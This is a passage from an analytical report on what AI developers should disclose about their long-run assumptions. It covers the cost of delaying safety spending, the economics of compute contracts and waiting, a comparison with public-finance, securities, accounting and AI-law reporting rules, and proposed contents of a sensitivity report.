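The catch-up share is *c* = *g* + (*g* − *s*) × *A* / *B*, where *g* is the goal, *s* is the current share, *A* is compute spending during the delay, and *B* is compute spending in the remaining years. The developer spends $103bn on compute in the first five years and $1,543bn in the other fifteen. After a five-year delay, its catch-up share is therefore 12% + 6% × 103 / 1,543, or 12.4%.

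| Length of delay | Safety spending missed | Share needed afterwards | Share needed if compute spending never grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 years | $6.2bn | 12.4% | 14% |
| 10 years | $24.9bn | 14.0% | 18% |
| 15 years | $57.4bn | 20.3% | 30% |

Delay appears to cost little because most of the spending comes late. The first five years are a quarter of the period but account for only 6% of the compute spending, so the developer can make up for them with a small part of its later budgets. If spending were flat, a five-year delay would raise the share by two percentage points instead of 0.4.

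These figures leave out interest, which the fiscal gap includes. If the developer had to make up its missed spending with 8% interest a year, it would need 12.9% after five years and 15.9% after ten. Whether to charge interest depends on what the target is for. A charity that invests the unspent money should count the return, whereas a developer that has spent it on other things has no such fund.

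The low catch-up share also depends on future growth, so a company that postpones safety spending is relying on its own growth forecast. Suppose the developer waits ten years and its compute spending then shrinks by 10% a year instead of growing by 5%. Its catch-up share would be 16.6% instead of 14.0%, and it would have to find the money while cutting everything else.

### Why the cost in money can mislead

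Taken literally, the formula allows almost any delay. If the developer kept its share at 6% for 19 years, it could still reach its target by spending 71% of its year-20 compute on safety. That would not be equivalent to spending 12% throughout, because the models of the first 19 years would have received only half the planned safety work.

The calculation counts early and late work equally, but safety knowledge may be needed before a particular capability arrives. The table below shows the developer's total safety spending up to several possible arrival dates. All three plans reach the same total by year 20.

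| Capability arrives at the end of | No delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | $12.3bn | $6.2bn | $6.2bn |
| Year 10 | $49.9bn | $45.0bn | $24.9bn |
| Year 15 | $114.7bn | $112.0bn | $100.7bn |
| Year 20 | $197.5bn | $197.5bn | $197.5bn |

If the four dates are equally likely, a developer that waits five years will on average have done 16% less safety work when the capability arrives than one that didn't wait. With a ten-year delay, the average shortfall is 28%. These shortfalls are larger than the increases in the catch-up share, which rises from the original 12% to 12.4% after a five-year delay (3% higher) and 14.0% after a ten-year delay (17% higher). The difference is greatest for the five-year delay, which appears to cost almost nothing but halves the safety work done if the capability arrives in year 5.

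A developer also can't hire enough trained people at short notice just by spending more. A new safety researcher may need several years of study and supervised work, and each supervisor can take on only a few. If the developer raises its share to 12% in year 1, its safety budget grows by $0.9bn that year. If it waits ten years and goes straight to 14%, the budget grows by $8.1bn in one year, and the developer may not find enough researchers to use it well. If the safety budget can grow by at most 50% a year, the developer falls another $7.2bn short in years 11 and 12 and needs a share of 14.7% from year 13. The extra cost still looks small, but the safety work is delayed further.

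Some research has to happen in order, too. If a programme has five stages, each taking a year and depending on the results of the one before, a fivefold budget won't finish it in one year. A developer could run several versions of each stage at once, which would help if the main risk is choosing the wrong approach.

On the other hand, money spent later may buy more. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, then $1bn in year 10 buys as much as $3.7bn in year 5. If the developer sets its target in computation instead of dollars, it needs only 12.2% after a ten-year delay, because the first decade contains just 3% of the 20-year computation. Researchers will also have better tools. Anthropic already reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development work, and a similar shift in safety research could make each later researcher more productive. Late research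 can also study the systems that are causing concern, whereas early researchers have to guess what those systems will be like.

Which effect is larger depends on the kind of work. A new AI model can't be tested until it exists, and testing benefits from cheap compute. Basic research into how to control such models may take years and need little compute, so it gains little from waiting for lower prices. The models of safety spending reflect this split. Early work does better in Gan's model, while saving does better in Cook and Corlouer's when the problem is hard and the deadline is distant.

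A report on safety spending should therefore state how a delay would affect outcomes as well as how much money it would cost. For a five-year delay, the illustrative developer could report that it would need a 12.4% share afterwards, would have done half the planned safety work by year 5, and would reach the planned year-5 total about 15 months late. Past spending is only a stand-in for results, so a developer that can name the result it needs, such as a working test for a dangerous capability, should give the expected date of that result with and without the delay.

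The current safety share reveals little of this. Auerbach (2015) compared several economies and found the same problem in public finance. For many countries, current debt and deficits bore little relation to whether policy was sustainable, and some with comfortable short-term figures had very large long-term problems. Similarly, a developer with a 6% safety share may be on track or far behind, depending on what it has to know and by when.

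### Cancelling a compute contract late

With compute, the late adjustment may be a cut. Suppose a company commits $100bn in equal payments over five years, and 80% of each payment is fixed, meaning that the company owes it even if it cancels. That is close to the share that Reuters reported for Anthropic's expected spending. If *K* is the size of the contract, *f* the fixed share, *n* its length and *m* the number of years already paid for, cancelling saves:

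(1 − *f*) × *K* × (1 − *m* / *n*)

| When the company backs out | Payments remaining | Still owed | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing | $100bn | $0 | $100bn |
| Just after signing | $100bn | $80bn | $20bn |
| After year 1 | $80bn | $64bn | $16bn |
| After year 3 | $40bn | $32bn | $8bn |

Signing a take-or-pay contract immediately removes $80bn of the possible savings, and each later year removes only another $4bn. While the cost of delay builds up gradually for safety spending, nearly all of it arises at signing for these contracts. A company that plans to review its commitments every year will therefore review these contracts too late to avoid most of the loss.

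The percentage of a contract's value that is fixed isn't enough to calculate what a late change would save, because the timing of the fixed payments also matters. If the first four years were fully fixed and the fifth fully cancellable, 80% of the value would still be fixed, but cancelling after year 3 would save $20bn instead of $8bn.

The company might recover some of the fixed payments by renting the capacity to someone else. If it cancelled after year 1 and the rent covered 40% of those payments, it would recover about $26bn on top of the $16bn saved. But a company usually wants to cancel because demand has fallen, and its rivals may be trying to shed capacity at the same time. If the rent covered only 10%, it would recover $6.4bn.

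### Ordering compute late

Avoiding long contracts also has a drawback, because new compute takes about 12 to 18 months to arrive, in Anthropic's recent experience. To have new capacity at the start of year 3, a company with an 18-month lead time must order it in the middle of year 1, before it can see how demand develops over those 18 months.

The shortage caused by a late order depends on the lead time and the growth rate. Suppose the illustrative developer has enough capacity today and orders more only when it runs out. If demand grows 25% a year, the developer will need 25% more capacity than it has after 12 months and 40% more after 18. If demand doubled every year, it would need 2.8 times its capacity after 18 months and could be unable to serve most of its customers.

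A developer can fill part of the gap with more expensive short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, but only if a supplier has some to spare. When chips are scarce, the gap is harder to fill because other developers are likely to run short at the same time and bid for the same chips.

A company can compare the two mistakes directly. Let *o* be the loss on each dollar of compute it orders and doesn't need, and *u* the loss on each dollar it needs and hasn't ordered. If *p* is the probability that it will need the next dollar of capacity, ordering is worthwhile when *p* × *u* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *o*, which means:

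*p* > *o* / (*o* + *u*)

With 80% of the payment fixed, *o* is 80 cents. If the company could buy the same compute later for 50% more, *u* is 50 cents, and it should order only capacity that it has at least a 62% chance of needing. If it couldn't buy any at short notice, it would lose sales instead. If the missing compute would have earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar, as Anthropic's did in the second quarter of 2026, and other costs didn't change, *u* would be $1.08 and the threshold would fall to 43%. This threshold is rough because $2.08 is an average, and the last dollar of compute may earn a very different amount.

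Contract terms change the threshold just as much. If a shortage costs 50 cents but only 20% of the payment is fixed, the company should order anything it has at least a 29% chance of needing. A supplier that offers flexible terms can therefore win larger orders, though it will probably charge for taking on the risk.

### When waiting is worth more than acting early

The threshold above assumes that the company must decide now. If it can wait and learn more, an order that looks profitable today may still be a mistake. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It exists when a decision is hard to reverse and useful information will arrive later.

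If demand is strong, signing the same $100bn contract now earns the company $60bn after all costs. If demand is weak, the company cancels after year 1, having committed itself to $84bn, and recovers $34bn through use and resale, so it loses $50bn. With even odds, signing now is worth $5bn on average. If the company instead waits a year to find out whether demand is strong or weak, higher prices and missed sales cut its profit in the strong case to $40bn, but in the weak case it signs nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $20bn on average, four times as much as signing now.

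In general, waiting is better when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *p* × *w*

Here *p* is the probability of strong demand, *L* is the loss that waiting avoids if demand is weak, and *w* is the profit that waiting gives up if demand is strong. With *L* at $50bn and *w* at $20bn, the company should sign now only if the chance of strong demand is above 71%. If it could not wait, it should sign if the chance is above 45%. Between 45% and 71%, signing now is better than never signing, but waiting is better than either.

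The value of waiting depends on how reliable the year's news is. If it points to the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting is worth $11bn, which is still better than signing now. At 60%, waiting is worth $2bn, and signing now is better. The switching value, at which the two options are equal, is two-thirds. A year of sales data might be that reliable for predicting next year's demand, but it is unlikely to be for demand in the 2040s, so waiting a year does little to improve a decision that depends on the distant future.

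The company could negotiate better terms instead of waiting. If it would lose only $10bn in the weak case, it should sign now whenever the chance of strong demand is above a third. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are closer to such terms than its large cloud contracts are.

For safety spending, the argument often favours acting early instead, because the spending is easier to reverse than the harm. A developer that raises its safety share from 6% to 12% for five years spends an extra $6.2bn, and it can stop at any point. If it waits and the work proves necessary, it may already have released a model it can't fully recall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the early work will be needed. By the same formula, spending early is worthwhile if being late would cost more than $55bn. The developer must judge whether a serious accident would cost that much, but it can at least state the figure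 and defend its view.

Some safety decisions are harder to undo. A charitable funder with a fixed pool of money can't spend early grants again later. A large early programme built around the wrong kind of AI system could also tie up scarce researchers for years. Waiting is more valuable in these cases if the funder expects to learn which research works and still have time to act on it.

Waiting therefore makes most sense for long, fixed commitments when reliable news will come soon and supply will still be available. Early action makes more sense when lead times are long, when the organisation can reverse the step cheaply, or when being late could cause permanent harm. It also makes sense when the organisation would learn more by starting than by watching, as often happens in research.

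An organisation can also act on part of a decision now and wait on the rest. Social Security has a deficit of 0.64% of taxable earnings even under the low-cost assumptions, so Congress could make a change of roughly that size now with little risk of regretting it. A developer can likewise sign long contracts for the compute it would need in its weakest plausible scenario, and pay more for flexible terms on anything above that.

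## What reporting rules already require

An accounting standard requires the US Treasury to publish the cost of delaying budget reform. AI companies have no such obligation, but parts of securities law, accounting standards and some new AI laws require them to disclose assumptions about the future. These requirements are less extensive than the public-finance rules.

### Long-term projections of the US government

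The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) writes the accounting rules for the US government. FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 36* (SFFAS 36, 2009) requires the government to project its receipts and non-interest spending, assuming "current policy without change". The government must also report its fiscal gap. If projected spending exceeds receipts, it must explain "the likely impact of delaying action".

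Current policy can differ from current law. Congress funds many programmes for only a year or two at a time, so a literal reading of the law would show their spending falling to zero. SFFAS 36 allows the government to assume that such programmes continue, but requires it to explain the most significant departures from the law. A list of signed compute contracts has the same defect as a literal reading of the law, because it shows spending falling as contracts end.

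The government must also publish alternative scenarios that each change one or more significant assumptions. It has to consider scenarios that make the gap smaller as well as larger, but it chooses which assumptions to change and by how much, and it doesn't have to show a worst case.

The projection period must be "sufficient to illustrate long-term sustainability", and the Treasury uses 75 years. The government must also discuss what happens after that period, which makes it harder to hide a problem just beyond the last year. It must give the significant reasons for changes in the figures from one year to the next, such as a later starting date, new legislation or revised assumptions. Readers can then tell a worse forecast from the cost of a year's delay.

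SFFAS 36 remains in force. FASAB's *Handbook by Chapter* still listed it in May 2026, and the Treasury Department's *Note 24. Long-Term Fiscal Projections* (2026) applies it to the 2025 financial year.

GAO's *U.S. Government's 2025 and 2024 Consolidated Financial Statements* gives no opinion on the projections, mainly because of uncertainty about one assumption, that projected reductions in Medicare cost growth will happen. The cost of delay gets even less scrutiny, because SFFAS 36 places it in the supplementary information, which the Treasury labels unaudited.

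### The voluntary international guideline

Governments elsewhere can follow RPG 1, *Reporting on the Long-Term Sustainability of an Entity's Finances* (2013), a guideline from the International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB). A government can comply with the board's accounting standards without following RPG 1, but it can't claim to follow RPG 1 unless it meets all of the guideline's requirements.

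A government that follows the guideline must disclose its key assumptions, its discount rate, and the period it has chosen and why. It must explain that projections are not forecasts and are unlikely to match what happens. The guideline also warns that assumptions become less reliable as they age, so a government should consider updating its projections more often when markets are volatile.

RPG 1 is weaker on sensitivity. It requires a government to disclose "the results of any sensitivity analyses" that could significantly affect its projections, but doesn't require it to carry any out. Nor does it require an estimate of the cost of delay. It mentions the fiscal gap only in a glossary, as an example of an indicator that a government might use.

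Its treatment of risk is more helpful. For services, revenue and debt, a government must discuss its capacity to change course and its vulnerability to things it can't control. A town that can raise its own property tax has some capacity, while one that relies on national government grants is vulnerable to changes in the national budget. The same distinction would apply to an AI company that can cut its research budget but is vulnerable to losing customers.

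In January 2026, IPSASB (2026) added a climate standard for the public sector. It covers climate risks and opportunities that "could reasonably be expected to affect" an organisation's long-term fiscal sustainability, including whether it can keep its services running.

### Social Security's three ways of showing uncertainty

The Social Security Act requires the programme's Trustees to estimate income and spending for only the next five years and to include a statement of the programme's long-term actuarial status. The chief actuary must also certify that the assumptions are reasonable. Much of what makes the Trustees' report useful, including its particular methods for showing uncertainty, comes from established practice rather than the Act's requirements.

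The Social Security Trustees' report varies its assumptions in three ways (Social Security Administration, 2026). It first sets out a best estimate, a low-cost case and a high-cost case, with the main assumptions for each in a table. The low-cost case combines higher fertility, slower gains in life expectancy and faster wage growth with several other favourable changes. An appendix then varies one assumption at a time. Finally, a model runs 5,000 simulations in which most of the key assumptions vary at random.

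The methods give quite different ranges for the year in which the reserves run out:

| Method | Range for the year reserves run out | Width |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost and low-cost cases | 2032 to 2048 | 16 years |
| Middle 95% of simulations | 2032 to 2039 | 7 years |

The first range is wider because nearly all the assumptions are unfavorable in the high-cost case and favorable in the low-cost case. In a simulation, low fertility may coincide with fast wage growth, and their effects partly cancel out. The Social Security Trustees don't consider either method superior.

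Linking assumptions can also narrow a range. The high-cost case assumes low interest rates, which slow the growth of the programme's accumulated shortfall and make it look smaller. In the simulations, interest rates are essentially independent of costs, so the shortfall can grow quickly even when costs are high. The simulations therefore don't produce the narrower range for this measure that a reader might expect.

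The Social Security Trustees warn that the true uncertainty could be greater than the published range from their simulations. The model relies on past variation, leaves out some variables, such as retirement and marriage rates, and may miss large shifts unlike any in the historical record. An AI company would have a harder time using this method because it has less data than the Trustees, who can draw on between 25 and more than 100 years of data for each variable.

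They also review the assumptions every year and publish the effect of each group of revisions. In 2026 they cut the assumed long-run fertility rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which contributed to the larger deficit. They separately reported how much new legislation had added to it.

US state and local government pensions have a simpler rule. Statement 68 of the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) requires employers to recalculate their net pension liability with a discount rate one percentage point higher and one point lower. For example, $100m due in 20 years is worth about $26m today at 7%, $31m at 6% and $21m at 8%. Because GASB fixes the size of the change, employers can't make their pensions look safe by testing a tiny change, and readers can compare results across employers. But the test covers only one assumption, and a one-point change may be more plausible at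 some times than at others.

### What listed companies must disclose about the future

Companies that sell shares to the US public must follow the SEC's Regulation S-K. Item 303, which covers management's discussion of the business, contains three relevant requirements.

A company must describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to materially affect its revenue or income. It must also disclose known events that are reasonably likely to change the relationship between its costs and revenues. An AI company whose contracted compute payments are about to rise faster than its sales would probably have to disclose this. But it could usually do so in words, without publishing a growth assumption or calculating the effect of lower growth.

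Item 303 also requires an analysis of "material cash requirements from known contractual and other obligations". The company must cover the next 12 months and, separately, the period beyond them. Until 2021, the SEC required a table that divided obligations into four periods, the last for everything due after more than five years. The SEC dropped this requirement as part of a wider simplification. Anthropic published a table of obligations anyway, but another company could describe its long-term payments much less precisely.

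The third requirement concerns critical accounting estimates, which are uncertain and could materially affect a company's results. The company must explain why each estimate is uncertain and, where the information is material and reasonably available, give "the sensitivity of the reported amount" to the assumptions behind it. The estimated useful life of chips could qualify. If a company owns $12bn of chips, yearly depreciation is $2bn with a six-year life and $3bn with a four-year life.

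This sensitivity requirement applies only to amounts in the accounts. Demand in 2035 affects whether a company can pay for its contracts, but a forecast of that demand may not affect any number the company reports today.

Item 305 requires large companies to estimate how changes in interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices would affect their financial instruments. One permitted method is a sensitivity analysis, normally with a change of at least 10% in the market rate or price. An AI company may therefore have to calculate how a small rise in interest rates would affect its bonds, but not how a fall in demand would affect its ability to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for compute.

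### Changes the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC is now rewriting many of these rules. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a 23 November overview by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K. The firm expects some final rules in early 2027 and doubts that all the changes would survive a new administration. Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that proposals on business, risk and governance disclosures are still to come.

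One proposal would let companies report every six months instead of every three. Companies could still publish results more often (WilmerHale, 2026). Less frequent reports would matter a good deal for AI companies because their obligations change fast. Anthropic's total commitments rose by $5.5bn in the eight days between two amendments to its prospectus.

Another proposal would let more companies follow lighter rules. According to Dunshee (2026), companies under those rules would provide two years of financial statements and management discussion and would not need an auditor's report on their internal financial controls. Management would still have to assess those controls.

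Both proposals would require some companies to disclose less. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that disclosure should focus on what is material to investors. That could make reports shorter and clearer, but companies could easily leave out long-run assumptions by arguing that effects 15 years away don't matter to investors today.

### Purchase obligations and leases

US accounting rules require more detail about some contracts than the SEC does. Under ASC 440, the rules on commitments, a company must disclose the fixed part of certain unconditional purchase obligations, such as take-or-pay contracts. It must give the total and, where it can determine them, the amounts due in each of the next five years.

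The rule covers only contracts that have more than a year to run, that the buyer cannot freely cancel, and that the parties negotiated as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will provide the goods or services. A contract that helps a small data-centre company borrow money to build would meet the financing condition. A contract with a cloud company that pays for its data centres out of its own profits might not, even if the buyer owes just as much.

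ASC 842 requires a company to show the lease payments due in each of the next five years and combine the rest into one total. This schedule includes only leases that have started. The company must also provide information about significant leases that haven't started yet, but it doesn't have to break them down by year. These rules partly explain the gap between the two totals Anthropic gave on 2 November.

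A five-year schedule hides most of the payment timing for very long contracts. Suppose the illustrative developer had signed fixed contracts for all its compute over the next 20 years. The developer would report $103bn across the five yearly columns and $1,543bn, or 94% of the total, as a single figure for later years. A reader couldn't tell whether most of that money was due in year 6 or year 20.

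Neither rule requires a company to estimate the revenue it needs to make the payments or the cost of cancelling its contracts. The schedules show what the company owes if it keeps those contracts, but not how it would manage if demand fell.

### International accounting rules

Most countries outside the US use international accounting standards for listed companies. One of these, IAS 1, requires a company to disclose "assumptions it makes about the future" that could lead to a material change in the value of its assets or liabilities. This covers only changes within the next financial year, and IAS 1 expressly does not require companies to disclose budgets or forecasts. It gives sensitivity figures as one example of what a company might disclose. These provisions move to IAS 8 from 2027.

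A more demanding rule applies when a company tests whether goodwill has lost value. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for an acquisition above the value of the assets it can identify. Under IAS 36, if a reasonably possible change in a key assumption would lead to a loss, the company must disclose how far that assumption would have to move before the loss begins. This is a switching value, although the standard doesn't use the term.

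Suppose a company carries a data-centre business at $10bn in its accounts and estimates that it is worth $11bn if revenue grows by 8% a year. If the $1bn margin would disappear at 6% growth, the company must report the margin, the 8% assumption and the two-percentage-point fall. It must also allow for the effect of slower growth on its other assumptions, which avoids one of the main problems with changing a single number at a time.

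IAS 36 also limits how optimistic long-run forecasts can be. Management's detailed forecasts should normally cover no more than five years. After that, the company must assume a steady or declining growth rate unless it can justify an increasing one.

These requirements show that companies can calculate and publish switching values in their ordinary accounts. But the requirement to publish them applies only to parts of a business with significant goodwill or similar assets. A company that signs a $100bn compute contract without buying another business may never have to calculate one.

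### Climate scenarios

The climate standard IFRS S2 covers much longer periods. It requires a company to use scenario analysis to assess how well its strategy would hold up under climate change. The company must disclose which scenarios it used, why it chose them, the period they cover and its key assumptions. It must also say how it defines the short, medium and long term.

The standard also comes closer than other company rules to addressing late adjustment. A company must describe its "capacity to adjust or adapt its strategy and business model", including whether it has money available and could repurpose existing assets. A company with long-lived factories would have to consider whether it could convert or close them, but would not have to calculate how much more that would cost in 2035 than today.

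IFRS S2 lets a company with few resources or little exposure use a simple, qualitative analysis. Even a large company may omit figures for the financial effects if those figures would be too uncertain to be useful. That exemption is sensible for some climate risks, but a similar one for compute could excuse companies from quantifying the assumptions that matter most.

The standard applies only where governments adopt it, and the US has not. The standard's most recent amendments, from December 2025, concern greenhouse gas emissions rather than scenario analysis.

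### Why a prospectus rarely contains projections

A US company that publishes a projection risks a lawsuit if the projection turns out badly. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduces this risk. Its safe harbour protects a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour covers projections of revenue and capital spending, and the assumptions behind them.

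But the safe harbour excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering" and statements in financial statements that follow US accounting rules. A company therefore lacks this protection when it first sells shares to the public, which is when investors know least about it. If its prospectus contains a material misstatement, investors can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them.

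The exclusion still allows projections, and Regulation S-K encourages them if management has a reasonable basis. It says companies should disclose the most important assumptions, and suggests that two or three years may be a reasonable period for some companies, while others can't justify going beyond the current year. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, offers some protection to projections made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Even so, lawyers usually advise against including a projection, because a company gains little from publishing a number that investors might later use in court.

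Shell companies known as SPACs provide some evidence that the legal risk affects behaviour. They raise money on the stock market and then merge with a private business, which becomes public without a traditional share sale. Many published revenue projections for several years ahead, partly because they believed the safe harbour covered mergers. In 2024 the SEC made clear that the safe harbour would not cover them. The comparison isn't perfect, since SPACs also tended to buy young businesses with little revenue to report, and many of their projections proved far too optimistic.

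That experience supports the exclusion, because protection can encourage careless forecasts as well as useful ones. But the exclusion also means that a company can warn at length about demand in its prospectus without saying how much demand it needs. Anthropic's warning about shrinking margins, for example, included no estimate.

Now that its share sale is over, Anthropic can use the safe harbour for projections that it publishes separately from the sale. The SEC can also create further exemptions, and Atkins suggested one in February 2026. According to *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026), it would protect companies from lawsuits over failing to report how highly publicised events had affected them. The 1995 law had a different purpose, which was to make it safer for companies to disclose more.

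### What telecom investors could not see

During the dot-com boom, telecom companies spent heavily on fibre-optic networks because they expected internet traffic to grow very fast. Executives at WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days. AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated in 1998 that it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Investors often heard the faster rate but had little access to the traffic data needed to check it.

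Some companies also made it hard to see how much genuine demand they had. *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) describes Global Crossing, which built a worldwide fibre network and went bankrupt in 2002. The SEC alleged that the company had not adequately disclosed that some of its sales were "reciprocal in nature", meaning that it was also buying capacity from those customers. Its results increasingly depended on such deals.

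Suppose two telecom companies each sell the other $100m of network capacity for 20 years, and both pay in full at the start. Neither has gained any cash. If each spreads the sale over the contract, it reports $5m of revenue a year. But telecom companies often published another measure, called "cash revenue", which counted the whole payment at once. On that measure, both would report $100m in the first year, which an investor might take as evidence of fast-growing demand.

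Global Crossing later settled a class action by investors for $325m, and several former executives faced criminal charges. As Connor and colleagues point out, such arrangements sometimes complied with the technical accounting rules. The SEC complained that investors had not received the information they needed to understand the company's finances.

This history is limited evidence about disclosure. Telecom companies also had too much debt, and the price of capacity fell sharply as new networks opened, so better reports might not have saved Global Crossing. Lawsuits also follow collapses, so the record contains few companies that hid their assumptions and did well. The history does show that investors can learn too late what a growth figure depends on, even when companies publish detailed accounts.

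Connor and colleagues, who work at a consulting firm that advises on securities disputes, see similar risks in AI. A chipmaker may invest in an AI developer, which rents computing from a cloud company, which buys chips from the chipmaker. Each company can report growth, even though some of the money has circulated among them. Suppliers also publish the value of contracts they have signed but not yet fulfilled, and that figure depends on whether their customers can pay. Anthropic's commitments are part of its suppliers' expected revenue, so Anthropic and its suppliers may be relying on the same forecast of demand for AI.

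At least two groups of investors sued Oracle over its AI spending in early 2026. One group alleges that the company didn't adequately warn them how much more debt it planned to raise. The other also cites Oracle's growing dependence on revenue from OpenAI. These allegations concern future borrowing and customer demand rather than errors in past accounts.

### What AI rules leave out

The new AI laws deal mainly with dangerous capabilities and accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and report serious safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally.

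SB 53 does not require developers to report or project how much money, staff or compute they devote to safety. A developer could halve its safety budget without having to report the cut, provided it still followed its framework. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition might apply to a safety share that a developer chose to publish.

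New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for a published framework and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It doesn't require a safety budget or a long-run projection either.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer therefore has to estimate compute before training ends, but only for one model and over a short period.

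The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also requires a kind of projection. Signatories sort models into tiers of risk and must give "estimates of timelines" for when they expect to develop a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. This is probably the closest any AI rule comes to requiring the information a safety plan needs, because the estimate indicates when the safety work has to be ready.

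The code also requires signatories to give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money and computing power. It sets no minimum and doesn't require signatories to publish the amounts. Signatories send the timelines to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary of the framework. A signatory could therefore predict that it will have a much more dangerous model in two years and not say publicly how its safety budget will change before then.

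In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might examine safety spending, but the article describes no commitment to publish a safety figure or a projection.

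### The requirements compared

Of the rules and practices below, only the US government's standard explicitly requires reporting the effect of delay. Several require assumptions, but few specify which ones an organisation must test.

| Rule or practice | Assumptions | Sensitivities | Horizon | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASAB's SFFAS 36 | Required | Alternative scenarios, chosen by the government | Long enough to show sustainability; 75 years in practice | Required if projected spending exceeds receipts |
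| IPSASB's RPG 1 (voluntary) | Required | Significant results of any tests carried out | Chosen by the organisation, with reasons | None |
| Social Security Trustees' report | Published in full | Three cases, single changes and 5,000 simulations | 75 years | Published by practice |
| GASB Statement 68 | Required | Discount rate one point higher and lower | Life of the pension benefits | None |
| SEC Item 303 | Known trends; assumptions behind critical estimates | For amounts in the accounts, if material and reasonably available | Next 12 months, and beyond | None |
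| ASC 440 and ASC 842 | Main judgements about leases | None | Five separate years, then one total | None |
| IAS 1 | Required if they could soon change reported values | Suggested as an example | Next financial year | None |
| IAS 36 | Required for significant goodwill | Switching value, if a plausible change would cause a loss | Usually five years of forecasts, then steady or declining growth | None |
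| IFRS S2 | Required for climate scenarios | Scenario analysis, sometimes without figures | Short, medium and long term, as the company defines them | Capacity to adapt, but no cost |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None for safety resources | None | None | None |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Required for timelines to higher-risk models | Date ranges allowed | Until the next tier of risk | None |
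| White House accord (voluntary) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

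## What a sensitivity report should contain

Most of what an AI company should disclose about its long-run assumptions already appears in some accounting rule or established practice, but no rule brings it together or applies it to compute and safety budgets. A sensitivity report could do both in ten items, some of which extend an existing standard while others are proposals.

| Item | Status | Nearest existing basis |
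|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and the decision it serves | Proposal | None |
| Definitions and denominators | Partly existing | ASC 440 and ASC 842 for contracts and leases; none for safety shares |
| Ranked drivers, with the source of each range | Partly existing | SFFAS 36 and RPG 1 require the assumptions, but no ranking |
| Switching values | Existing for goodwill | IAS 36 |
| Combined cases | Partly existing | SFFAS 36 scenarios; Social Security simulations |
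| What the company held fixed, and why | Proposal | Epoch AI's practice |
| Structural alternatives | Proposal | None |
| Cost of delay at several start dates | Existing for the US government | SFFAS 36; the Treasury chooses the dates |
| Changes since the last report | Existing for the US government | SFFAS 36 |
| Past projections compared with outcomes | Proposal | Epoch AI's practice |

### The reason for each item

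A company should begin with the conclusion it wants readers to accept and the decision that depends on it, because these determine which assumptions matter. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) recommends testing the one result the model is meant to support across the whole chain of calculation, not each part separately.

The report should next define its figures, since a percentage without its total is easy to misread. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gave Anthropic's 6% and 12% safety shares with the sample week and the right totals in two sentences, while Ghaffary named the wrong total. A company can make misquotation less likely by putting the total in the same sentence as the percentage. For commitments, it should say whether the figure includes conditional contracts and leases that haven't started.

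The list of drivers should give a low value, a high value and the source of each range. A range based on signed contracts deserves more trust than a manager's guess, but the two look the same in a table. NUSAP, a notation that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz published in 1990, shows the difference by attaching a "pedigree" to each number, which includes a score for evidence ranging from direct measurement of a large sample to crude speculation. Assumptions with a weak pedigree and a strong effect on the result need the most scrutiny, and for an AI company, growth in the 2030s will almost always be one of them.

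Even a range based on judgement can have a stated source. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of two inputs, and used the answers to check its scenarios. These colleagues may well share blind spots, but readers at least know whose judgement they are relying on.

Switching values help readers who distrust the ranges. Combined cases, which change several inputs at once, show interactions that single changes miss and that can be large. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) describes estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate. The estimates varied more than fivefold when analysts varied population growth, the spread of irrigation and the equation linking them together.

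A company should also list the inputs it did not vary, or readers may take those numbers as certain. Epoch AI held three inputs fixed across its scenarios and explained why. Two of them hardly affected the result. The third, the way compute is spread across models, affected it more than investment did, but Epoch AI found investment easier to define and interpret as a single value. This candid explanation lets readers see that the gap between the scenarios leaves out the effect of one of the main drivers. The form of the model is also an assumption, so the company should at least show the result with a different growth curve.

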